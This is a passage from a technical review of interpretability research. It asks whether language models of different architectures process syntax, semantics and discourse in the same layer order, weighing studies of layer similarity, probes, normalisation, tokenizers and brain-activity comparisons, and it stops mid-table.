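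The most similar layers were generally at similar relative depths, but the deeper model's extra layers weren't always spread evenly. Between an 80-layer Llama and a 32-layer Mistral, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while the Llama's middle layers matched far fewer layers in Mistral. Absolute layer number is therefore better than relative depth for matching those early layers. The same may be true of the first peak that Bogdan found in another 80-layer Llama, which was close to the smaller model's peaks by layer number.

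The climbing example doesn't fit relative depth exactly either. It pairs layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, with layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. These layers are at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48. Matching by relative depth would have paired Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13. Counting from the output gives both of the example's pairs exactly, since layers 10 and 20 are each 22 layers below the top, and layers 30 and 40 are each 2 below it.

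Wolfram and Schein's significance test can't distinguish between these rules. It compares the average similarity inside a diagonal band with the average outside it. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, the band pairs layer j of the shallower model with layers j to j + n − m of the deeper one. For models with 12 and 48 layers, layer 6 would be paired with layers 6 to 42, so both cases in the worked example would count as matches. For the Llama and Mistral comparison, the band covers 61% of all layer pairs. A significant result shows that similarity depends on depth, but the evidence for relative depth in particular comes from the positions of the most similar layers.

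The pattern also depends on the input. With random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models still matched, because both sets of layers grouped strings by their last few characters. The middle layers didn't match, and the diagonal disappeared.

### Learned maps between layers

Csordás and colleagues asked whether a deeper model does new kinds of computation or spreads the same computation over more layers. They trained a separate linear map from every layer of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen2.5 14B, and measured the relative error:

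error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

where h_large is the larger model's vector at one layer, h_small is the smaller model's vector at another, and f is the map between them. If the deeper model did something new in its extra layers, those layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. Instead, layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, though some ranges were easier to predict than others. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the larger model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

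That conclusion depends on a single pair of models from one developer. The two models use the same tokens and were not trained to imitate each other, but models in one series may still share much of their design and training data. The error also gives most weight to the largest entries. If Qwen2.5 14B has the extremely large entries that Li and Subramani found in smaller Qwen2.5 models, a map could score well by predicting mainly those. A good linear prediction shows that one layer's information is available in another, but the two layers may still perform different steps.

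*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports a less favourable result for linear maps between models from two families, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. It tested whether one model's output matrix could produce correct answers from the other model's translated vectors. The maps worked only near the top of the network. However, the output matrix is trained on last-layer vectors, so this test may underestimate how well the middle layers correspond.

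Sudakov and colleagues removed the requirement that each layer have a single partner. They trained a small network to predict all of one model's layers from all of another's, for 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The network learns a weight for each source layer:

predicted layer ℓ = F(α_ℓ1 h_1 + α_ℓ2 h_2 + …)

where h_j is the source model's vector at layer j, the weights α are positive and add up to 1 for each target layer, and F converts the mixture into the target model's format. The weights can differ from one text to another. Deeper target layers generally drew on deeper source layers, as relative depth would predict, but each drew on a band of neighbouring layers. Restricting each target layer to one source layer made the predictions worse.

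Their comparison also shows that some scores barely distinguish between the rules. When they predicted a smaller model from a larger one, relative depth scored 0.757 on the retrieval measure R@1 and counting from the output scored 0.759, but on P@1 relative depth led by 0.918 to 0.874. The learned weights beat both rules on both measures. A band of useful source layers doesn't necessarily mean that one model has split a step across several layers, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and mixing them may just average out noise.

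### Agreement across five architectures

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared models from different developers at fixed relative depths. The models were four Transformers and Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention. The five models have 1 to 2 billion parameters and 16 to 48 layers.

The team wrote 200 short inputs, including questions, ambiguous sentences and computer code, and later wrote a second set of 200 as a check. For each model and depth, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each input and measured the distances between inputs. They calculated the rank correlation between two models' distances. The main analysis used 160 inputs per set, leaving out code and non-English text because their vectors were far from all the others in every model.

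| Relative depth | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.90 and 0.93 in the two sets |
| Middle of the network | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| Last layer | 0.64 and 0.65 |

Gabriel and colleagues don't count the high agreement at the embedding layer as evidence of shared processing, because inputs that share words will be close together in any model before any layer has run. Agreement was lowest at 25% depth and recovered at the last layer, where each model prepares its prediction of the next token.

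These results seem to conflict with those of Wolfram and Schein, who found that middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones. But Wolfram and Schein reported the similarity between each layer and its best match, while Gabriel and colleagues compared layers at the same fraction of depth. If corresponding middle layers are at slightly different relative depths, comparing layers at the same fraction will miss some of the similarity. The two studies also used different texts and token vectors, and a correlation over all distances measures something different from an overlap of nearest neighbours.

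The models also seem to share much of their information at the middle depths, despite the low correlations there. Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between models and tested whether a translated vector was closest to the same text's vector in the other model. At the middle depths, this worked for 56% to 67% of the texts in the first set, compared with about 3% by chance. When they allowed only rotations of each model's 100 main directions, it worked for 26% to 40%. A general linear map thus seems to convert the shared information better than a rotation does.

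### Similarity and linguistic order

None of these comparisons uses linguistic labels, so two models that both handled discourse first and syntax last would produce the same diagonal as two models that followed the hierarchy. In Wolfram and Schein's climbing example, many of the neighbours shared by layers 10 and 20 ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The two models grouped the texts alike, possibly because of this stock phrase.

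A diagonal doesn't even require separate stages. Imagine two models whose vectors change smoothly from one arrangement of texts, a, to another, b:

vector at relative depth t = (1 − t) · a + t · b

If two models start with the same arrangement of token representations and change it steadily into the same final arrangement, their layers will match perfectly at equal relative depths, even if neither model has a stage for syntax or meaning. Real decoders start with token identity and end with a prediction, so some of their similarity could come from this kind of gradual change.

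In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested which properties support agreement between models. They compared 16 encoders and decoders, mainly at the second-to-last layer, again by correlating distances between sentences. The correlation was 0.48 across varied sentences but only 0.33 among a group of sentences with the same syntactic form and different content. This group had the lowest correlation of the five kinds they tried, at every depth.

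They then altered the sentences given to one model but not the other. Altering the scope of logical words, such as what a negation applies to, reduced agreement much more than altering sentence structure, event roles or discourse. A high similarity score may therefore depend very little on the distinctions the hierarchy is supposed to order.

Some of the shared progression probably concerns meaning. When Wolfram and Schein gave one model English book passages and another model the German translations, layers at corresponding depths still matched weakly, and the middle layers were the most similar. Shared word forms can explain little of this similarity. But meaning here could include topic or style as well as semantic roles. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which studies how concepts form across layers, leaves open whether matches at equal depth are specific to a concept or would appear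 for any content.

Two models can also share an order of tasks without similar representations, because a probe may need only a few of a vector's thousands of dimensions. Suppose that 10% of the variation in each model's vectors encodes tense, and the other 90% encodes something unrelated in the other model. With one direction for each part,

CKA = 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.01

The two layers look almost completely different, but a linear probe can read tense perfectly from both. If the same held for syntax at a later layer and semantic roles at a still later one, the models would have the same task order but almost no measurable similarity.

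### Related models are not independent observations

Wolfram and Schein's 24 models form 276 pairs, but they come from only five developers. Nine are Llama models from Meta, six are Gemma models from Google, and three each are from Mistral, Microsoft and TII, the developer of Falcon. Sixty pairs compare models from the same developer, and the other 216 cover only ten combinations of developers. At least four models are instruction-tuned copies of others in the set, and different developers train on much of the same web text. BERT-base and BERT-large, whose similar relative depths provided early support for stretching, also share a developer and training text.

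Related models tend to agree for reasons that say nothing about Transformers in general. If ten unrelated models all place syntax before semantics, and either order is equally likely by chance, the probability of that result is 1 in 1,024. If the ten models are really two families whose members always agree, the probability is 1 in 4. For partial dependence, a standard approximation is

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

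where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their results. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 2.

Neighbouring layers in a model have similar vectors because they share the residual stream, so they are not independent. A simple t-test on Wolfram and Schein's data treats every pair of layers as a separate observation, and gives a p-value of at most 0.0000008 for every pair of models. To allow for the dependence between layers, Wolfram and Schein cut each table of similarities into blocks of 5 by 5 layers and reassembled randomly chosen blocks many times. This preserves the similarity between neighbours but removes the diagonal pattern. The largest p-value rose to about 0.005, or 0.015 with larger blocks.

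Every pair of models still passed, so the diagonal is real for these 24 models. However, the block method accounts for related layers but doesn't correct for related models, so it can't show how likely the pattern is in a model from a sixth developer with different training data.

The same caution applies to smaller comparisons. At the last layer, Gabriel and colleagues' four weakest pairs all included Mamba, so they reflect one unusual model rather than four separate findings. Their results also show that related inputs can raise the agreement expected by chance. The models initially seemed to agree closely on which categories of text were similar, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation fell to 0.81 without code and non-English text, and random groupings of the remaining inputs averaged 0.63, probably because all the models respond to word length and rarity.

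A safer test of a shared order would count each family once, or leave out one developer at a time and check whether the result holds. If a researcher predicted in advance that syntax comes before semantics, and the models from all five developers in Wolfram and Schein's study fitted the prediction, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03, regardless of how many model sizes each developer had released. This calculation assumes that the five are independent, which is doubtful because their training data overlaps.

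## Which architecture differences could create or hide a common order?

Models from different developers usually differ in more than one respect. BERT and Llama, for example, differ in the direction of context, the training objective, the tokenizer, the width of the vectors, the feed-forward network, the training text and the number of layers. Some of these differences can hide an order that two models share. Shared features can also create a resemblance unrelated to linguistic levels.

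### Context and training objective

Encoders and decoders usually differ in training objective as well as in the direction of context, because next-token prediction would be pointless if each position could attend to the token being predicted.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared BERT-base with two models that predict the next token, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M. Pythia is an ordinary decoder and Mamba works without attention, but they are similar in size and learned from the same collection of text. One of the team's measures was prompt entropy, which describes how evenly the token vectors of one text spread over the available directions:

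prompt entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the total spread that lies along the i-th main direction. In an invented case with four directions, equal shares give an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has 97% of the spread and the others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17.

Entropy stayed high throughout BERT but dipped strongly in Pythia's middle layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-token training, which they think leads the model to filter out non-local details in those layers. They found a similar dip in AIM, an image model trained to predict the next patch of a picture, but not in four image models with other training objectives.

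Their Mamba result counts against this explanation, since Mamba was also trained to predict the next token but had a much flatter curve. Li and Subramani's finding that some decoders compress their middle layers far more than others also counts against it. Next-token training may encourage the dip, but something else must also affect its size.

Entropy can also dip without any linguistic property moving to another layer. In the invented case, a probe could still read tense perfectly from one of the directions with 1% of the spread, if that direction contained little noise. Two models could therefore have the same decoding order but very different entropy curves.

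Encoders and decoders looked alike when Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks that use text vectors, such as sorting reviews or grouping articles by subject. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer in each of BERT, Pythia and Mamba did better than the last layer, and the best layer was often near the middle. These tasks mix topic, word choice and sentence meaning, so the shared peak can't be assigned to a linguistic level.

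They came closest to changing the context of a single model when they compared Llama-3-8B with two LLM2Vec models, which other researchers had made by letting Llama's tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones and training it further. The version with unsupervised training had higher prompt entropy than the original Llama, as the BERT result would suggest. The version with an extra supervised stage had lower entropy than the original, even though it also used context from both sides. In this case, the supervised training reversed the apparent effect of context.

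### The turn towards the next token

According to Lad and colleagues, a decoder's last layers narrow down the next token. In "The nurse thanked Maria", the top-layer vector for "thanked" should favour words such as "Maria" or "her", so details about "thanked" are useful there only if they help predict the next word. BERT instead learns to predict the word at the vector's own position.

Properties of the current word therefore probably peak below the top layer in any decoder, which could help explain why encoders and decoders formed separate clusters in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study of word features.

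A decoder's turn toward predicting the next token can also hide an order. Suppose probes in a 24-layer encoder improve until layer 14 for semantic roles and until layer 20 for discourse relations. A decoder might build up the same information at the same rate but start to discard it at layer 15 to make room for the prediction. Its peaks would then be at layers 14 and 15, only one layer apart instead of six, and a different random seed could reverse their order.

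Preparation for the next token may start long before the last layers. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the path from one token's vector to the next in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measures how sharply the path bends:

bend at token k = angle between (h_k − h_(k−1)) and (h_(k+1) − h_k)

where h_k is the vector of the k-th token at a given layer. The average bend fell from the early layers to a minimum around layer 23. Near the same depth, the bend at a token was most strongly correlated with the model's uncertainty about the next one. Skean and colleagues use the same measure and read a smooth path as a sign of global features. On that reading, GPT-2 XL would be most global in the middle, whereas the hierarchy puts the widest processing at the top. But the bend of a path is a long way from a test of discourse, and it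 may reflect something else entirely.

### The token that the probe reads

In a decoder, the vector for "bat" is the same at every layer in "The bat flew away" and "The bat broke in half", because the words that show which meaning is intended come later. A probe on "bat" can only guess the meaning from the earlier words. In an encoder, the same probe could succeed after one or two layers. A researcher who probed only this token might conclude that encoders resolve word meanings early and decoders never do.

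Reading the last token of the sentence gives both models the full context, but the information has to reach that token first, which can make it appear in deeper layers, as in Bogdan's filler test. Averaging all the tokens reduces this problem but mixes positions that had enough context with positions that didn't. A comparison of encoders with decoders should report results for at least two positions, because an order that appears at only one of them may come from the choice of token.

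### Tokenizers and scripts

If one model's vocabulary contains "untied" as a single token and another's contains only "un" and "tied", the second model has to combine the pieces before any layer can represent the word, so its lexical stage will seem to start later. The second model also splits the same text into more tokens, which increases the distances that attention has to cover and may push other properties into deeper layers.

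Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed the tokens while keeping the sentences the same. They rewrote texts in Hindi, Chinese and other languages in the Latin alphabet, then looked for parts of two Llama 3 and two Gemma 2 models that respond mainly to one language. For each neuron in the feed-forward networks, they estimated how often it was active in each language and calculated

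entropy = −Σ q_L log q_L

where q_L is language L's share of the neuron's activity. A neuron that is active almost only for Hindi has an entropy near zero and counts as associated with Hindi. They compared the sets for the original and the rewritten text with

overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in either set

The overlap was typically below 0.3. Just removing the accent marks from Hindi written in Latin letters produced another, largely separate set. The separation remained even in the larger models, which could translate the rewritten text well. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between normal and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. A comparison of layers across languages could therefore partly measure differences in writing systems.

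Verma and colleagues ran the same tests on features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a very large list. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between scripts rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 for ordinary neurons, but stayed low and flat across all layers for the sparse features. There was therefore a hint of a special role for the middle layers in the neurons but not in the sparse features, even though the model and text were the same.

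Sparse features can also bias comparisons between model families. The autoencoders for Llama keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while those for Gemma keep every feature above a learned threshold. This difference in method could make Llama and Gemma look more alike or more different than they are.

In both model families, probes could identify a text's language family from the early layers, but could identify features of the language's sound system only from the deepest ones. These are properties of whole languages, so the result doesn't establish an order for the levels within a sentence. Probe performance was also a poor guide to how much the model used particular neurons. Neurons that were still found after the words were shuffled were no better for these probes than neurons found only with normal word order. But switching off the first group multiplied Llama's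 perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2.79 in Hindi and 1.12 in English, while switching off the second group multiplied it by 1.08 and 0.96.

### Width and the size of the probing dataset

A linear probe can fit more training examples when the vectors are wider, whether or not those vectors contain more linguistic information. With d numbers per vector, it can almost always separate d + 1 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. That is 769 examples for BERT-base and 8,193 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The 50 original analogies in Bogdan's test are far below both limits, so a probe could fit them perfectly at every layer, and the differences on held-out examples would depend heavily on which of the many perfect fits training produced.

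Width is the same at every layer of a model, so it can't explain a peak by itself, but its effect can differ between layers. If the vectors in the middle layers use only a few directions, a probe is less able to overfit there than at the bottom or the top. The middle layers might then look best when the probe has little training data and lose that advantage when it has plenty.

Li and Subramani's linear probes identified the dictionary form of a word from BERT-base's top layer only 50.7% of the time. In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, BERT's own output step reproduced visible words from the same layer 94% of the time. The two tests used different texts and labels, and the output step isn't purely linear. It also learned what the vectors mean over the whole of BERT's training, while the probes were trained on few examples of rare words. So at least some of the apparent loss of word identity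 near the top of BERT probably comes from the probes.

Training each probe on datasets of several sizes would expose this effect, since an order that changes as the dataset grows reflects the probe rather than the model. Researchers can also reduce every model's vectors to the same number of dimensions, although this may remove the property they want to study. If both checks give the same order, width is unlikely to be the cause.

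### Normalisation

Every Transformer rescales its vectors to keep them in a manageable range, but designs differ in where they do it. With F for the attention or feed-forward part, the two most common arrangements are

pre-norm: new vector = h + F(norm(h))

post-norm: new vector = norm(h + F(h))

GPT-2 and Llama are pre-norm. They rescale only the copy of the residual stream that each sublayer reads, so the stream itself is a running sum. BERT is post-norm and rescales the whole stream after every addition, which shrinks what earlier layers added.

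A simplified calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that each of a 12-layer model's 24 parts adds a vector as long as the one it reads and at right angles to the current stream. In the post-norm model, every addition is followed by a reduction of the old content by a factor of √2, so the embedding's share of the final length is

(1/√2)^24 = 1/4,096

In the pre-norm model, whose additions all have the length of the original embedding, the share is

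1/√(1 + 24) = 1/5

In real models, updates can be smaller than the calculation assumes, or later layers can restore the word's identity. The calculation still gives a reason to expect word identity to fade faster in BERT than in GPT-2, even if both organise language in the same way.

Normalisation can also bias the probes. Researchers often discourage large probe weights by adding a penalty, λ‖w‖², to the training loss. If the vectors at layer 30 are ten times as long as those at layer 5, the probe can make the same predictions with weights one tenth the size, which reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. The residual stream of a pre-norm model tends to grow with depth, so a fixed penalty can favour the later layers. Rescaling the vectors to a common size before training the probe removes this advantage.

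### Activation functions

In the feed-forward network, older models usually pass each hidden value through GELU, a function that keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones. Many newer models use SwiGLU, which calculates two sets of values and multiplies them, so that one set controls how much of the other gets through.

*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* tracks how neighbouring layers become coordinated during training in six models from four families. Early in training, the main directions of change in the feed-forward networks of adjacent layers aligned, starting near the output and spreading back towards the input. This alignment lasted in the GELU models, Pythia and BLOOM, but gradually disappeared in the SwiGLU models, OLMo 2 and TinyLlama. The researchers conclude that the activation function determines whether the alignment lasts.

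Four families are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the activation function never varies within a family. If alignment had lasted in two of the four at random, the chance that those two would be the GELU families is 1 in 6. The GELU families are also older and were trained on different text from the others.

If the explanation is correct, Lad and colleagues' finding that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring layers may not generalise, because all eight of their models use GELU. Neighbours with aligned weights might be easier to swap, so SwiGLU models could tolerate swaps less well. Repeating the swaps on a model such as OLMo 2 would be enough to test this.

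Li and Subramani's curves for word identity show the same division. The table lists each family's design beside the shape of its curve. "Gated" covers SwiGLU and the similar GeGLU, which Gemma 2 uses.

| Family | Context | Normalisation | Feed-forward network | Word identity in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DeBERTa | Both sides | After each addition | GELU | Keeps falling |
| GPT-2, Pythia | Earlier only | Before each part | GELU | Keeps falling |
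| Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | Earlier only | Before each part | Gated | Partly recovers |
| Gemma 2 | Earlier only | Before and after each part | Gated | Partly recovers |
| OLMo 2 | Earlier only | After each part, before the addition | Gated | Partly recovers |

Neither the direction of context nor the placement of normalisation can explain the recovery alone, since GPT-2 and Pythia match Llama on both but don't show it. The feed-forward design fits the pattern in every row of the table, but so does age. The gated models all date from 2024 and had far more training text, so the comparison doesn't establish which difference caused the recovery.

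### Shared and repeated layers

If a linguistic level belongs to a particular layer, a model whose layers are all identical shouldn't have levels in any order. ALBERT comes close to testing this. It applies one set of weights 12 times, so each layer runs the same function on the output of the one before:

h_ℓ = f(h_(ℓ−1))

ALBERT uses the same weights at all 12 layers, so no layer can specialise in discourse. Koto and colleagues nevertheless found that probes for discourse did best on its last layer. Discourse information presumably became easier to read because each pass through the weights could build on the previous one.

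A sequence of peaks can therefore arise from repetition alone, so it doesn't show that different layers specialise in different tasks. This weakens the evidence for a hierarchy of specialised layers but doesn't affect the evidence for a hierarchy of information. However, Koto and colleagues did not test whether syntax peaks earlier in the same model.

Repeated layers also complicate relative depth. If a researcher runs a trained block of four layers three times instead of once, a 24-layer model has 32 steps without further training. A property that peaked at layer 18 of 24, above the repeated block, would peak at step 26 of 32, and its relative depth would rise from 0.75 to 0.81.

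### Training data and later tuning

Differences in training length may matter most in the middle layers, where meaning sits in the proposed hierarchy. Skean and colleagues measured Pythia-410M at several points during its 143,000 training steps. The early layers changed little after an initial period, while prompt entropy in the middle layers kept falling. They also compared Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found deeper dips in entropy in the larger ones. Comparing a briefly trained small model with a heavily trained large one would therefore mix the effects of training and size.

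Specialised training can change a profile too. Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained further on mathematical text and step-by-step reasoning, had higher and less variable prompt entropy than Qwen2.5. By contrast, further training had little effect on the accuracy curves for word identity and inflection in Li and Subramani's six pairs. Tuning may change the overall arrangement of the vectors without disturbing simple properties of words. These results don't show how it affects discourse, the level most likely to matter for following instructions.

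### Local, intermediate and global bands

*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Xu, 2025) makes the broadest claim that architecture modifies a shared hierarchy. Its first version, from May 2025, divided the layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and T5 into local, intermediate and global bands. A later version keeps the three bands but uses different models and a different method, so the two versions need to be assessed separately.

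The early division relied largely on attention span, the average distance between a token and the tokens it attends to. *Multi-Scale Manifold Alignment for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2025), a closely related paper, gives the same spans and cut-offs. In GPT-2, layers with a span below 15 tokens were classed as local, those between 15 and 30 as intermediate, and those above 30 as global. Of the 13 listed layers, 3 were local, 6 intermediate and 4 global. The table applies GPT-2's cut-offs to all the reported spans.

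| Model | Span, lowest to highest layers | Bands with cut-offs at 15 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.5 to 36.2 | Local, intermediate, global |
| BERT and RoBERTa | 17.3 to above 30 | Intermediate, global |
| T5 encoder | 12.4 to 27.8 | Local, intermediate |
| T5 decoder | 14.2 to 31.5 | Local, intermediate, global |

Any curve that rises from below 15 to above 30 will produce three bands, even if nothing changes abruptly. A straight line from 12.5 at layer 0 to 36.2 at layer 12 would put layers 0–1 in the local band, 2–8 in the intermediate band and 9–12 in the global band. The reported bands (0–2, 3–8 and 9–12) differ from these only at layer 2, so they provide almost no evidence of separate stages.

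The cut-offs also favour some architectures. If attention were spread evenly over a text of n tokens, the average span would be about n/3 in an encoder and n/4 in a decoder, because a decoder's early tokens have few previous tokens to attend to. An encoder therefore has a longer span than a decoder with equally focused attention. Doubling the text length doubles both figures. Zhang and colleagues described their bands as robust to input length and noise in the first version of their paper, but gave no measurements to support this.

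It is also unclear which GPT-2 they analysed. They gave its size as 1.5 billion parameters, which matches GPT-2 XL, but that model has 48 layers, as *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* confirms. The 12-layer GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. It also has only 12 sets of attention weights, while the list runs from layer 0 to layer 12.

### The revised version of the claim

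The later version is a more serious test. Zhang and colleagues studied four Llama and four Qwen models with 28 to 80 layers, and looked for places where neighbouring layers differ sharply. They combined three signals:

- the drop in similarity between neighbouring layers, measured by CKA;
- the relative change in the average score of seven linguistic probes;
- the difference between the two layers' attention patterns.

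The weights were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The team treated the prominent peaks in the combined curve as boundaries and found two in every model. It also resampled the data 1,000 times, reported each signal separately, tried other ways of combining the signals, and tested several noise levels in its interventions. These details let readers check how stable the boundaries are. Percentages in the table are relative depths.

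| Model | Layers | First boundary | First boundary by CKA alone | 95% interval for first boundary | Second boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 (31%) | 6 (19%) | 2–24 | 23 (72%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 (38%) | 3 (8%) | 3–29 | 28 (70%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 6 (19%) | 2–24 | 26 (81%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 (35%) | 3 (4%) | 3–62 | 55 (69%) |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 (6%) | 2 (6%) | 3–23 | 12 (38%) |
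| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 (5%) | 2 (5%) | 2–2 | 9 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 (25%) | 3 (11%) | 2–21 | 24 (86%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 (8%) | 4 (8%) | 3–36 | 28 (58%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model family largely determines where the boundaries fall. The first boundary is at 31% to 41% depth in the Llama models and 5% to 25% in the Qwen models. If this is right, matching layers by relative depth would work reasonably well among Llama models but fail badly between Llama and Qwen models.

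The intervals don't support such precise positions. For Llama-3-70B, the first boundary could be anywhere from layer 3 to layer 62. The team attributes the wide intervals to gradual transitions, which is plausible but hard to reconcile with its claim that the boundaries are discrete. Qwen1.5-14B is the only model the team counts as stable, but that model's second boundary, at layer 9, is outside its interval of 6 to 8.

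The separation between families also depends on how the signals are combined. By CKA alone, the first boundary falls at 4% to 19% of model depth in the Llama models and 5% to 11% in the Qwen models, so the ranges overlap. Using CKA alone also raises the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for Llama from 0.095 to about 0.55. In Llama-3-70B, the first boundary is at layer 3 or 4 by each of the three signals alone, but at layer 28 by the combined curve.

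The difference between Llama and Qwen may not be due to architecture. Both are similar decoders with pre-norm layers and SwiGLU, but they come from different companies and learned from different data with different tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues also report large changes between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, and acknowledge that the amount of training text, the number of layers and the later tuning changed together. They found a correlation of 0.17 between model size and the first boundary, but with only eight models, a 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to rule out an effect of size.

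The labels are the weakest part of the claim for a linguistic hierarchy. The team associates the global band with discourse but notes that all three labels are descriptions added afterwards. The boundary signal averages seven probes, so it can show that some information became easier or harder to decode, but not which linguistic level that information belongs to. The only discourse probe predicted a sentence's position in its paragraph.

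They added random noise to all the layers in one band and measured the quality of the text the model then wrote. If the labels were right, noise in the local band should mainly damage grammar, and noise in the global band should mainly damage coherence. In Llama-3-70B, the opposite happened. Grammar errors rose from 0.25 per text to 2.24 with local noise and to 12.16 with global noise, while coherence was lower after local noise (0.51) than after global noise (0.71).

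Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that sensitivity to noise in the local band varied by a factor of 493 between models. This figure compares 14 layers of Llama-2-13B with 3 layers of Qwen2.5-14B. The noise also had a fixed strength regardless of the length of the models' vectors, and the same noise disturbs a long vector less than a short one. When they compared the detected boundaries with randomly chosen ones, the detected boundaries showed no significant advantage in any of the eight models. They ran only 20 random trials per model and say that the test was too weak to be conclusive, so the causal importance of the boundaries remains unconfirmed.

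### Changing one factor at a time

A controlled comparison would train variants of one decoder of, say, 24 layers, each changing a single feature, such as the tokenizer, the width or the activation function. Everything else would stay the same, including the training text and its order. Training the baseline and each of seven variants with five random seeds would show how far peaks move by chance, and would require 40 models.

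Context and training objective need a small grid of their own, because one combination is useless.

| | Tokens see earlier context only | Tokens see both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Ordinary decoder | Useless, since the answer is visible |
| Recover hidden words | Rarely used, but possible | Ordinary encoder |

Comparing an ordinary encoder with an ordinary decoder changes both the context and the training objective. A rarely used third model separates these factors by combining the encoder's objective with the decoder's context. Any difference between this model and the encoder must therefore come from context, while any difference between it and the decoder must come from the objective, including where the model makes its prediction and how many tokens it learns from.

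Researchers should test all the variants on the same probing tasks and examples, at matched token positions and with vectors rescaled to the same size. They would compare the order of the tasks across layers separately from the gaps between them, since switching from post-norm to pre-norm might widen the gaps without changing the order. Removing syntactic information at one layer and testing semantic roles at later ones would show whether the switch also preserves the causal order.

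Training 40 models is expensive, but several public collections already hold some of the factors fixed.

| Collection | What varies | What stays the same | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin | Encoder or decoder, and size | Training text and most of the design | Context from objective |
| MultiBERTs | Random seed | Design, size and training text | Any difference in design |
| Pythia | Size and amount of training | Training text and its order | Depth from width, in most pairs of sizes |
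| Goldfish | Language and amount of text | General design and training method | Language from its tokenizer and script |

Ettin pairs encoders with decoders at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. MultiBERTs contains 25 BERT-base models that differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, so it can be used to measure how much a peak moves by chance. Goldfish contains small decoders, each trained on one of 350 languages.

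Neither Li and Subramani nor Skean and colleagues ranked syntax, semantics and discourse in the Pythia models they studied. Running the same probes on Ettin's paired encoders and decoders, with MultiBERTs to estimate variation between seeds, would be a relatively easy first test of whether the two share that order.

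## Does the match between model layers and brain activity support the hierarchy?

Some researchers compare a model's layers with human brain activity instead of with linguistic labels. They record brain activity while people hear or read a text, run the same text through the model, and find which layer best fits the activity in each brain region or at each moment. If deeper layers fit later responses, or regions further from those that first process sound, the model and the brain may handle language in a similar order. This comparison is more direct than the one in the aphasia study, which matched a damaged model's errors with patients' errors.

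### The brain score

The method resembles probing, with a brain signal in place of a linguistic label. Researchers train a linear regression to predict the recorded signal from one layer's word vectors, then calculate

brain score = correlation between the predicted and the recorded signal, on held-out text

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score near 0 means that the layer's vectors don't help.

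The layer that best predicts brain activity overall is weak evidence by itself about the hierarchy, because it varies between experiments. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, studied 304 people with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. They focused on layer 8 of the 12-layer GPT-2 because earlier work had found it predicted brain activity best. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and found the best fit at layer 7 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. In another study, layer 22 of the same model best fit recordings from electrodes in a frontal language region. The studies that bear on the hierarchy therefore measure how the best-fitting layer changes over time or across the brain.

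### Deeper layers and later responses

The strongest evidence for a shared order comes from Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*. Nine people with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast. The team ran the transcript through GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. For each electrode and layer, they fitted a separate regression every 25 milliseconds, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then calculated

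lag-layer correlation = correlation between ℓ and t_ℓ

where t_ℓ is the time at which layer ℓ's brain score peaks. A positive value means that deeper layers match later activity.

The table gives rank correlations for GPT-2 XL in four brain regions. "Predicted" words are those the model ranked as most likely to come next, and "unpredicted" words are those that were not among its top five predictions.

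| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words |
|---|---|---|---|
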